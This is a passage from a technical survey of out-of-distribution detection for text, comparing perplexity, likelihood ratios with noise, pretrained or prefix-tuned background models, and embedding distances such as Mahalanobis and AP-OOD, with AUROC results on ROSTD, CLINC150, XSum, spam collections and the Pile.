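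Labels also helped in a much simpler way. ROSTD's classes are very unequal in size, and a classifier trained on unequal classes tends to return something close to the training shares when an input tells it little. Gangal and colleagues therefore measured how close the classifier's probabilities were to those shares:

S(x) = −KL( p(y | x) ‖ r(y) )

where r(y) is the share of class y in the training data. This raised the AUROC on ROSTD from 0.708 for ordinary confidence to 0.958, about the same as plain likelihood. Comparing the probabilities with equal shares gave only 0.769. A developer can make this change without training a second model.

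### Stronger models on the same requests

The ratio's large lead over confidence on ROSTD came partly from a weak classifier. Podolskiy and colleagues tested the ratio again, with uniform noise and the same noise rate of 0.5, and compared it with the confidence of several classifiers:

| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio (LSTM) | 0.977 | 0.835 | 0.914 |
| Confidence, LSTM | 0.737 | 0.817 | 0.909 |
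| Confidence, word counts | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.915 |
| Confidence, RoBERTa | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.971 |

Even the confidence scores of a classifier that ignores word order worked far better on ROSTD than the LSTM's. RoBERTa, which benefits from pretraining, beat the ratio on all three datasets. The ratio's results also differed from those first reported, with 0.977 instead of 0.947 on ROSTD and 0.835 instead of 0.900 on SNIPS. Podolskiy and colleagues report that the background model varies a lot between training runs because the vocabulary is so large, and that it can still learn the meaning of requests from noisy text. If it does, dividing by it cancels part of the evidence needed for detection.

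RoBERTa's advantage doesn't depend on a large labelled dataset. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) trained it on five examples per ROSTD intent, or 60 requests in total, and its confidence detected out-of-domain requests with an AUROC of 0.921. The plain LSTM language model, trained on 30,521 unlabelled requests, had a higher AUROC of 0.954.

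Better language models may also reduce the need for either correction. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 Small trained from scratch on the same ID requests scored 0.991, higher than the LSTM with both labels and a background model. They used perplexity instead of total likelihood, but ROSTD requests are so short that this probably explains little of the difference.

### Other sources for the background

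Real OOD text seldom resembles ID text with random words in it, although such noise is a convenient proxy. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that image detectors trained on perturbed inputs fail on certain OOD datasets. Large language models can now write more realistic OOD text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used such text in place of real OOD data on nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and reports much lower false positive rates than earlier methods, with a rate of zero in some cases.

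Even a proxy that models language well can be unsuitable for the task. Zhang and colleagues, whose Llama 2 experiments appeared in the section on length, found that plain likelihood detected spam better than a ratio did on two collections of messages. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Those words are also improbable under the proxy, which was a model of general language, so dividing by it removes a useful sign of spam.

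Blanchard and colleagues propose using the inputs that the system actually receives. Suppose a fraction π of incoming texts are OOD and the rest come from the ID source. The ratio of a text's probability among all incoming texts to its ID probability is then

p(x | incoming) / p(x | ID) = (1 − π) + π · p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

The right-hand side rises with the ideal ratio, so both rank inputs in the same order. A developer could train the second language model on unlabelled user requests, without knowing π or which requests are OOD. Blanchard and colleagues tested the idea with simpler density estimates, not language models.

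For text, the main difficulty is that OOD requests may be rare. If 10% of requests are OOD, a text that is 50 times as probable under the OOD source as under the ID source has a ratio of 5.9, compared with 0.9 for a text that only the ID source produces. If 0.1% are OOD, the two ratios are 1.049 and 0.999, and small errors in either model could easily reverse their order. The formula also holds only if the ID requests haven't changed since the developer collected the training data. If users have started asking about alarms in new words, the second model will learn those words too, and the detector will flag the requests that use them.

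## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its pretrained original

A pretrained language model can serve as the background model without any extra training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of it on in-distribution (ID) text, and the detector measures how much fine-tuning changed the probability of each new input. Texts like those in the training data become much more likely, while out-of-distribution (OOD) texts should gain little or become less likely. The method has four steps:

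1. The developer keeps the pretrained model unchanged and fine-tunes a copy on ID text, without labels.
2. The detector computes the log-likelihood of each new input under both models.
3. It subtracts the fine-tuned model's log-likelihood from the pretrained model's:

   S(x) = log p_pre(x) − log p_ft(x)

4. It flags the input if S(x) is above a threshold chosen on held-out ID texts.

In the table below, the fine-tuned probabilities of "set an alarm" and "send money now" come from the first section, and the rest are invented. The last two columns are OOD scores in nats.

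| Request | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Plain score, −log p_ft | Ratio score, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set an alarm | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻² | 3.2 | −7.6 |
| snooze my Zumba alarm | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | −9.2 |
| how are you | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| send money now | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.7 |

The plain score ranks the Zumba alarm as the most suspicious request because "Zumba" is a rare word. But both models give the word a low probability, so most of its effect cancels in the ratio, which ranks both alarm requests below both OOD requests.

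Zhang and colleagues, whose Llama 2 experiments appeared in the section on length, fine-tuned most of their models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that adjust them. They trained for 10 to 20 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. Because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, a detector needs only one copy of the large model in memory and runs it twice per input, once with the adjustment and once without.

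### General language as the background

Zhang and colleagues argue that the background model should reflect what people know about OOD text, mainly that it is language. Meaningful sentences are a tiny fraction of possible character strings. A constant background does not account for this, and random word replacement produces sentences that nobody would write. A model pretrained on a large part of the web gives "what goes well with navy blue" a reasonable probability, so a detector can use the ratio to identify it as ordinary English that has little to do with alarms.

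Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, found that the log-likelihood from a background model trained on noise mostly tracked input length, with correlations between −0.79 and −0.95 on four datasets. They suspected that dividing by the background model's likelihood helps mainly by removing the effect of length, which a detector can do with less computation by dividing by the number of tokens. With the same kind of LSTM, perplexity had a higher AUROC than this likelihood ratio on two of the four datasets and a slightly lower one on the other two.

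Results from noise ratios can also be hard to reproduce. Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.931 for their ratio in distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. A table of earlier results in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists 0.064 for the same method and datasets.

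The pretrained background makes an assumption of its own. Ouyang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive the ratio from Bayes' rule:

P(ID | x) = p(x | ID) · P(ID) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of x among all the inputs the system receives, and the pretrained model approximates it. But people talk to an assistant differently from how they write web pages. Fine-tuning on ID requests therefore also raises the model's likelihood for many OOD requests, because they too are phrased as requests.

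### From GPT-2 to Llama 2

Jin and colleagues compared the ratio with several other scores, using GPT-2 Medium as the pretrained model. Two of their datasets were ROSTD and SNIPS, the sets of assistant requests from the previous section. The others were question titles from the programming site Stack Overflow and search-result snippets, with some topics held out as OOD. The figures are AUROCs.

| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS | Stack Overflow | Search snippets |
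|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ratio, LSTM | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.700 | 0.821 |
| Perplexity, LSTM | 0.988 | 0.924 | 0.724 | 0.818 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.989 | 0.937 | 0.778 | 0.824 |
| Fine-tuned/pretrained ratio, GPT-2 | 0.992 | 0.953 | 0.798 | 0.803 |
| The same ratio per token | 0.993 | 0.944 | 0.785 | 0.827 |
| Contrastive clustering | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.837 | 0.947 |

Jin and colleagues' own method, contrastive clustering, doesn't use likelihoods. It trains a small sentence encoder to group ID texts into clusters while keeping the representations of different sentences apart, then flags texts that land where ID texts are sparse. It beat the likelihood ratio on every dataset, by a wide margin on the search snippets. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Jin and colleagues chose the number of clusters using detection performance on a validation set that included OOD texts.

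The table also shows that the pretrained model added little. The ratio scored at most 0.02 higher than perplexity under the same fine-tuned GPT-2, and it scored 0.02 lower on the search snippets.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that GPT-2 was too small for a fair test. They repeated the comparison with much larger models, running the competing methods again on their own splits of the data:

| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
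|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ratio, LSTM | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
| Contrastive clustering | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Llama 2 13B, plain likelihood | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.820 |
| Llama 2 7B, ratio | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Llama 2 13B, ratio | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
| Distance to labelled classes | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

The ratio was the best method that doesn't use labels, and on SNIPS it also beat the one method that uses them. Mistral 7B, a model from another company, gave similar results, with ratios of 0.992, 0.987 and 0.913.

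The evidence that model size made the difference is weaker. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely changed the results, and on ROSTD the GPT-2 ratio had already reached 0.992. Contrastive clustering scored 0.997 on ROSTD in its original paper and 0.990 in the new runs, so the ranking there changed as much because clustering scored lower as because the ratio scored higher. The SNIPS figures in the two tables aren't comparable, because Jin and colleagues averaged over five random choices of OOD intents, while Zhang and colleagues used one fixed choice (weather and restaurant bookings).

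The gap between plain likelihood and the ratio may also overstate the benefit of comparing the two models. The plain score is not corrected for length, and it may come from the pretrained model (see the section on length). If it does, part of the improvement comes from fine-tuning rather than from the comparison.

On CLINC150, the method with labels scores much higher, 0.982 against 0.915. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because CLINC150 has 150 ID intents, which makes its labels much more informative than the few in SNIPS or ROSTD.

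### Tuning a prefix instead of the model

Prefix-tuning leaves the pretrained model's weights unchanged and learns a set of vectors, called a prefix, that each layer processes as if they came before the text. Ouyang and colleagues trained a prefix for GPT-2 Small on in-distribution text. They then scored each text by the ratio of its probability with the prefix to its probability without it, where a high ratio indicates in-distribution text. They tuned about 10 million parameters, compared with 124 million for full fine-tuning, and a developer with many applications can store one prefix for each.

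| Score | CLINC150 | IMDB → Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ratio, LSTM | 0.902 | 0.908 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.907 | 0.889 |
| Prefix ratio | 0.928 | 0.993 |
| Prefix ratio with labels | 0.943 | 0.996 |
| Prefix ratio with OOD examples | 0.954 | – |
| Prefix ratio with both | 0.967 | – |

The 0.928 on CLINC150 is higher than Llama 2 13B's 0.915, even though Llama 2 13B is about 100 times as large. The two papers may have prepared the data differently, but the result makes it unlikely that model size is the main obstacle on this dataset.

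Ouyang and colleagues found that most of the OOD requests their detector missed began with the same two words as many ID requests. "Can you" opens 6.1% of ID requests and 6.6% of OOD requests. A left-to-right model scores these words before it reaches the part that reveals the topic. Web pages seldom begin with "can you", so the phrase is much more likely under the fine-tuned model than under the background model, which makes the whole request look more in-distribution. If the background model represented OOD requests, the phrase would be about equally likely under both models and would add almost nothing to the score.

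The row with OOD examples supports this explanation. The researchers trained a second prefix on 250 OOD requests from CLINC150 and used it to compute the background probability. The AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.954, a larger gain than they got from using all 150 intent labels. A few hundred real OOD requests may therefore help more than a much larger background model. Unlabelled user requests, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed using, could serve the same purpose if enough of them are OOD.

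When the training data has class labels, each class gets its own short prefix, and the detector uses the class whose prefix gives the text the highest probability. For CLINC150, a total of 300 prefix vectors gives each intent two.

The largest improvement over perplexity in these experiments is on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. The difference between them is a background shift, which a ratio should fail to detect if its background model has learned the same background as the ID model. A model trained on noisy film reviews still learns that "film" and "actor" are common words. A general model gives these words lower probability, so they remain evidence that a text is a film review. A general background model therefore avoids much of the ratio's theoretical weakness on background shifts.

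The figure of 0.993 is probably somewhat optimistic, because Ouyang and colleagues used the AUROC on a validation set with 10,000 Yelp reviews to decide when to stop training and how long to make the prefix. On this set, performance improved up to a prefix length of about 300 and then declined, which they attribute to overfitting. A developer with only ID text would have to make both choices using the loss on held-out ID text.

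### Misspelled spam

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, could be used to detect spam as OOD. In the last column, the background model is a second copy of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on spam.

| Collection | Plain likelihood | Ratio | Ratio with spam-tuned background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam (email) | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Enron (email) | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
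| SpamAssassin (email) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS (text messages) | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

The ratio did much better than the plain score on two collections and clearly worse on the text messages. The larger Llama model did even worse on the text messages, with a ratio of 0.810. This is probably because of the deliberate misspelling discussed in the previous section, which raises the plain score but cancels out in the ratio. The SpamAssassin emails contain header information, which is also unlike ordinary language.

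Length may be another reason, because Saghir's length-matched tests suggest that legitimate and spam text messages differ in length. That difference makes a total log-likelihood better at separating them, and the ratio removes part of this advantage. Nobody has tested both scores on length-matched messages to separate the two explanations.

A detector could use both scores and flag an input if either is too high. The ratio would catch fluent text about the wrong subject, and perplexity would catch text that isn't fluent under either model. Each threshold would have to be higher to keep the overall false alarm rate the same as with one score.

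### Short questions and generated answers

The ratio failed more seriously when Zhang and colleagues used it to find questions outside a chatbot's subject. One of the chatbots came from *MetaMath* (2023), which fine-tuned language models on rewritten and expanded versions of two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The ID questions were MATH test problems, and the OOD questions included some from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The ratio for the question had an AUROC of 0.214 on SQuAD, so it usually ranked a SQuAD question as more in-distribution than a MATH problem.

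Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to questions being short and uninformative. That would explain a score near 0.5 but not one far below it. A more likely cause is that the chatbot's training concentrated on answers. If fine-tuning never rewarded the model for predicting questions, their probabilities could drift in either direction. If their log-probabilities fell by 0.1 nats per token, a 60-token mathematics problem would score 6 and a 10-token quiz question only 1, which is the wrong order.

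Their remedy is to let the fine-tuned model answer the question and then score the answer. The total for question and answer splits into two parts:

S(question, answer) = S(question) + S(answer | question)

The tests covered each part, the total, and the answer scored without its question. The results are AUROCs for chatbots with 7 billion parameters. CaseHOLD contains legal questions, PubMedQA contains biomedical questions, and PIQA contains everyday practical questions.

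| ID → OOD | Question | Answer alone | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH → SQuAD | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MATH → PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| CaseHOLD → SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| CaseHOLD → PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| PubMedQA → SQuAD | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
| PubMedQA → PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

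Scoring the answer given the question raised 0.214 to 0.739 for mathematics, but it reversed the ranking almost completely for legal questions against practical ones. Because the fine-tuned model writes the answer, the average score over its possible answers to a question q is

E[S(answer | q)] = −KL( p_ft(· | q) ‖ p_pre(· | q) )

The divergence on the right measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's answers to that question. The score therefore works only if fine-tuning changed the answers to ID questions more than the answers to OOD questions. This condition may fail for a chatbot that has picked up a new style, because it may use that style on every question. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, the mathematics model divided 30 states by 50 and answered 30. The pretrained model would assign that answer a lower likelihood than the fine-tuned model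 would, so the question looks in-distribution. For another OOD question, the model repeated one sentence over and over. Both models predict repetition easily, so that answer should score near zero per token and be easier to detect as OOD.

Zhang and colleagues favour scoring the answer alone, which gave the most consistent results. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 only once in their tests, to 0.496, but it was also close to chance when GSM8K was the ID set and the OOD set was SQuAD or BoolQ (yes/no questions). The best choice differs between the mathematical, legal and biomedical chatbots, and a developer would need OOD test questions to identify it. Generating an answer first also takes far more computation than scoring a question.

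### Why the ratio still depends on length

The ratio score is a sum over tokens, so it grows with length like any other total. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, illustrate this with a general model and a model of one subject. Suppose the general model gives every token a probability of 0.1, and the subject model gives each token 0.05 in an ID text and 0.01 in an OOD text. For a text of T tokens, the score is then

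T · ln 2 for ID text, and T · ln 10 for OOD text

An in-distribution text of 10 tokens and an out-of-distribution text of 3 tokens both score 6.9, so no fixed threshold separates the two kinds of text at all lengths.

With a fine-tuned copy, the effect of length depends on whether fine-tuning also makes OOD text more likely. If ID texts score −0.7 per token and OOD texts +0.3, a threshold of zero works at every length. But if ID texts score −1 per token and OOD texts −0.4, a five-token ID text scores −5 and a 20-token OOD text scores −8. The longer text looks more in-distribution, which is the opposite of the bias in plain likelihood.

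This bias probably helped the ratio achieve its almost perfect results in the newsgroup tests, because the ID posts were much longer than most of the OOD texts. It can't fully explain those results, though, because the ratio did just as well when the OOD texts were full-length film reviews.

Dividing the score by T removes the trend, but in the experiments by Jin and colleagues it helped on two datasets and hurt on two. They suggest that the background model had already corrected for most of the effect of length. The best possible score is the ratio for the whole text. A long text that looks slightly wrong at every token gives stronger evidence than a short one, and dividing by T discards that difference. The total is safer when lengths are similar, and the average when lengths vary widely and the models are imperfect. Separate thresholds for different length bands, chosen on held-out ID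 texts, work with either score.

### Checking a chatbot's output

Emde and colleagues apply the per-token ratio to what a chatbot writes instead of what a user asks. In their medical test, the chatbot was Llama 3 8B, and the ID model was a much smaller GPT-2-style model trained from scratch on biomedical questions and answers. The system returns an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x only if

log₂ p_chatbot(y | x) − log₂ p_ID(y) ≤ k · T

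At the best threshold, with k at 5.35 bits per token, it rejected 99% of answers on other subjects and 1% of medical ones.

Because the ID model never receives the prompt, an attacker can't influence it directly. The rule also guarantees that, if the system makes only one attempt, the probability that it returns a particular answer y is at most 2^(kT) · p_ID(y), whatever the prompt. But strict bounds reduce the share of benchmark questions that get a correct and accepted answer. That share fell from 73.4% to 66.7% when every off-topic answer in the test set had to meet a bound of 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when the bound was 10⁻¹⁰.

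Ignoring the prompt also causes mistakes. A tax chatbot's ID model gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about tax returns or how often to shower, though it is a good answer only to the first.

These experiments used newer models than Llama 2, but with a small separate ID model instead of a fine-tuned copy. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists comparing a fine-tuned model with its pretrained original among methods for large language models, and cites the work on Llama 2. Barkley and colleagues tested Qwen3, a newer family, on CLINC150 and reached 0.903 with its 4-billion-parameter model, but they measured distances between internal representations and did no fine-tuning. How much the ratio would improve with newer pretrained models is therefore still unknown.

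### What in-distribution means for a pretrained model

Llama 2 and GPT-2 were trained on so much web text that it probably included film reviews, spam and requests to set alarms. These kinds of text are therefore unlikely to be OOD in the sense of being new to the model. Zhang and colleagues instead define in-distribution by the fine-tuning data, which matches what a developer usually wants to know.

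In theory, the overlap between the two sets of data does little harm. If a small share of the pretraining text came from the ID source, the pretrained model's distribution is a mixture of ID text and everything else. Dividing the mixture's probability by the ID probability ranks texts in the same order as the ideal ratio, as it did for unlabelled user requests.

Memorised text is a problem in practice because the pretrained model already predicts nearly every token with a probability close to one, and fine-tuning can't raise that much further. A legal assistant might therefore flag a contract that consists mostly of standard clauses as out-of-distribution, even though the assistant should handle such contracts.

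For somebody who wants to know whether a text is unusual for the pretrained model itself, the ratio is the wrong tool, and plain perplexity is closer to the question. The evidence comes from the OLMo tests in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, which the first section mentioned. The researchers took a set of true and false statements and made altered versions of it with typing errors, extra punctuation, unusual word order, or translations into French and Spanish. For each statement they looked up how often its six-token sequences occur in the corpus, averaged the counts and took the logarithm:

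log [ (1/m) · Σ c(gᵢ) ]

where c(gᵢ) is the count of the i-th sequence and m is the number of sequences. Versions with higher counts had lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

That correlation was calculated from averages for 12 versions of the dataset, not from individual statements, and it accounts for only about half of the variation between versions. The count also has flaws, since one very common phrase can dominate a statement's average.

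*AP-OOD* tests individual texts, with the whole pretraining corpus as ID. Besides the Twitter text and reports mentioned in the first section, the OOD sets included texts about Covid, clinical texts and posts from the forum 4chan. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90 on the Covid texts, 0.86 on the clinical texts and 0.65 on the 4chan posts. A corpus that broad contains both easy and difficult text, so its perplexities vary widely, and an unfamiliar source stands out only if it is harder to predict than most of the corpus.

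## Perplexity against distances between embeddings

A model computes a vector for every token in a text, and a detector can use these vectors instead of the token probabilities. The usual method averages them into one vector for the whole text, called an embedding, and measures its distance from the embeddings of in-distribution (ID) texts. The most common such distance is itself a likelihood, computed for embeddings instead of tokens, although papers often present these distances as the alternative to likelihood.

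### Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, developed the method for models that turn one text into another, such as summarisers and translators. (Ren also led the earlier work on likelihood ratios for bacterial DNA.) If the final layer gives a text of L tokens the vectors h₁, …, h_L, its embedding is

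z = (h₁ + … + h_L) / L

The developer fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of the ID training texts. The Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the detector counts how many standard deviations each one lies from its mean, squares these numbers and adds them up. The negative log-density of the same Gaussian in d dimensions is

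−log p(z) = ½ MD(z) + ½ log |Σ| + (d/2) log 2π

The last two terms are the same for every text, so flagging texts with a large Mahalanobis distance is the same as flagging texts with a low density. This is Bishop's 1994 proposal applied to embeddings.

The relative version subtracts the distance from a background Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of general text:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Apart from a constant, this is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio with a background model. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero. Their standard deviations are 10 and 1 for ID text, and 10 and 5 for general text.

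| Embedding | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (40, 0) | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 25 | 1 | 24 |

The second text is odd both for general text and for the ID source, and the relative distance does not count that kind of oddness. The third text is ordinary for general text but very unusual for the ID source, so it keeps a high score.

### Perplexity of the input and of the output

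When papers compare these distances with perplexity, they can mean two different things. Earlier sections mostly used the perplexity of the input, which comes from p(x). A summariser or translator also gives a probability to the output y that it generates from x, and the perplexity of that output is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_t₋₁, x) )

where T is the number of output tokens. This comes from p(y | x), so it is closer to classifier confidence than to p(x). It can be low for a very strange input if the model has a stock response. Ren and colleagues found that a summariser trained on BBC articles often produced "All images are copyrighted" when they gave it articles from CNN.

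That summariser was PEGASUS Large, fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 XSum texts and the background Gaussian to 10,000 web texts from a collection called C4. They did this separately for input and output embeddings. The figures are AUROCs:

| OOD texts | Output perplexity | MD, input | RMD, input | MD, output | RMD, output |
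|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom (news) | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| ForumSum (forum threads) | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Output perplexity ranked CNN and Daily Mail articles as slightly more in-distribution than new BBC articles, while the relative distance separated the two groups well. A logistic regression trained to tell XSum embeddings from C4 embeddings did better on these articles, at 0.997 for input embeddings. But it gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to chat dialogues, while the relative distance placed that news between the BBC articles and the dialogues.

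Ren and colleagues conclude that perplexity is ill-suited to OOD detection. Their evidence supports this for output perplexity, but the comparison doesn't include the perplexity of the input articles.

Output perplexity is more useful than embedding distance for judging summaries of articles from a familiar source. Ren and colleagues had human raters grade 100 summaries from each of four datasets, then measured how well each score's ranking agreed with the grades, using Kendall's τ (1 for full agreement, 0 for none). Among XSum summaries, low perplexity had a τ of 0.256 and low relative output distance only 0.053. With all four datasets pooled, perplexity had a τ of 0.300 and distance 0.385, and summing the two scores' percentile ranks gave 0.415. The distance identifies unfamiliar articles, which tend to get bad summaries, but it barely separates good summaries from bad ones within a familiar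 source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) likewise advises reading these distances as signs of familiarity rather than as confidence in a response.

### Attention pooling

Averaging token vectors can remove the information a detector needs. *AP-OOD* illustrates this with two-token texts in which each token has a two-dimensional vector. ID texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text's average is close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups.

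The method replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. It learns several vectors w, and for each one it computes

a(w) = Σ αₛ · wᵀzₛ, with αₛ = exp(β wᵀzₛ) / Σ exp(β wᵀzᵣ)

where zₛ is the vector of token s and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens. A larger β puts more weight on the tokens that match w best. The OOD score compares the result with μ(w), the same quantity pooled over all the tokens of the ID corpus:

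S = Σ [ a(w) − μ(w) ]², summed over the learned vectors

(The paper uses the opposite sign and adds a constant.) In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two ID tokens have matches of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so a(w) is about 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a match of 0, so a(w) is 0. The ID texts score close to 0 and the OOD texts about 3.7. With β = 0, the weights are equal, a(w) is 0 for both groups, and the score has the form of an ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

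Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the vectors w to keep the scores of ID texts small. Setting every w to zero would achieve this trivially, so the loss also includes a term that penalises short vectors.

*AP-OOD* repeated the XSum experiment with 100,000 training texts:

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, output | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 | 0.638 |
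| Mahalanobis, output | 0.627 | 0.874 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.860 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.884 |
| AP-OOD, output | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| AP-OOD, input | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of XSum articles, the input version of AP-OOD wrongly accepts 4.7% of OOD articles on average, compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance. However, AP-OOD still uses some outlier data, because the researchers chose β and the number of vectors by testing on C4 texts. In a separate test, changing β from 0 to 0.25 raised the mean AUROC for inputs from 0.841 to 0.990.

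The output Mahalanobis distance scored 0.627 on CNN/DailyMail in *AP-OOD* and 0.944 in the earlier paper by Ren and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that Ren and colleagues fitted the ID Gaussian to summaries written by people, while *AP-OOD* appears to fit it to ones generated by the model. If so, the earlier detector could also pick up flaws in the model's writing.

Output perplexity did much better in translation than in summarisation. On eight sets of English sentences to be translated into French, *AP-OOD* reports a mean AUROC of 0.723 for perplexity, 0.715 for output Mahalanobis distance and 0.774 for its own method. It attributes perplexity's better result to the fact that a sentence has few good translations, so high perplexity suggests an unfamiliar input, but an article has many good summaries, so a summariser's perplexity can be high even on familiar articles.

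This explanation doesn't fit the earlier results. Ren and colleagues also tested English-to-French translation, and their perplexity scores on the same eight sets average only 0.46. On texts about information technology, they got 0.343 where *AP-OOD* got 0.913. The translators in the two papers had different training (2 million and 100,000 steps), and output perplexity evidently depends on such details.

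### Why the ranking changes on the Pile

Perplexity beat Mahalanobis distance when *AP-OOD* used Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, with the Pile as ID text. Earlier sections gave the perplexity results, and the distances complete the comparison:

| OOD texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Company reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
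| Covid articles | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical texts | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Twitter | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

The experiments differ in two ways. Pythia's perplexity measures the input directly, whereas the summariser's perplexity measured its confidence in its own output. The ID source is also much broader. XSum comes from one publisher, and a single Gaussian may describe it fairly well. The Pile mixes very different kinds of writing, and a Gaussian wide enough to cover them all also covers unfamiliar text that lies between them. Because both differences occur together, the results don't show how much each one matters. Testing a language model's input perplexity on the XSum articles would help to separate their effects.

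AP-OOD had the highest mean AUROC, but perplexity sometimes rejected more out-of-distribution texts once the thresholds were set. With each method's threshold set to accept 95% of Pile texts, AP-OOD also accepted 88% of the 4chan posts, while perplexity accepted 73%.

Mahalanobis distance ranked the 4chan posts as more in-distribution than the Pile itself, possibly because the posts cluster tightly, as the hateful tweets in Saghir's tests did. In those tests, distance ranked hateful and non-hateful tweets in the wrong order, but a linear classifier trained on examples of both had an AUROC of 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features did contain useful evidence. Saghir found the same contrast between sincere and ironic tweets (0.614 for the classifier and 0.435 for distance). In ten further comparisons, distance was reliably better than chance in five, and the other five were inconclusive.

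### How much the representation matters

A detector based on embeddings depends on what the model has learned to represent. Barkley and colleagues tested this by keeping the models frozen and comparing two detectors that use no labels. One is a Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian. The other, ReSCOPED, looks at the density near each embedding. It trains a small diffusion model to estimate s(z), the direction and rate at which the log-density of ID embeddings rises fastest, and computes

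T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how sharply the log-density curves. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, T(z) is ‖z‖² / d, which is close to 1 for nearly all samples and 0 at the centre. ReSCOPED flags values of T that are rare among ID texts, whether high or low, so it is a form of typicality test. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
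|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

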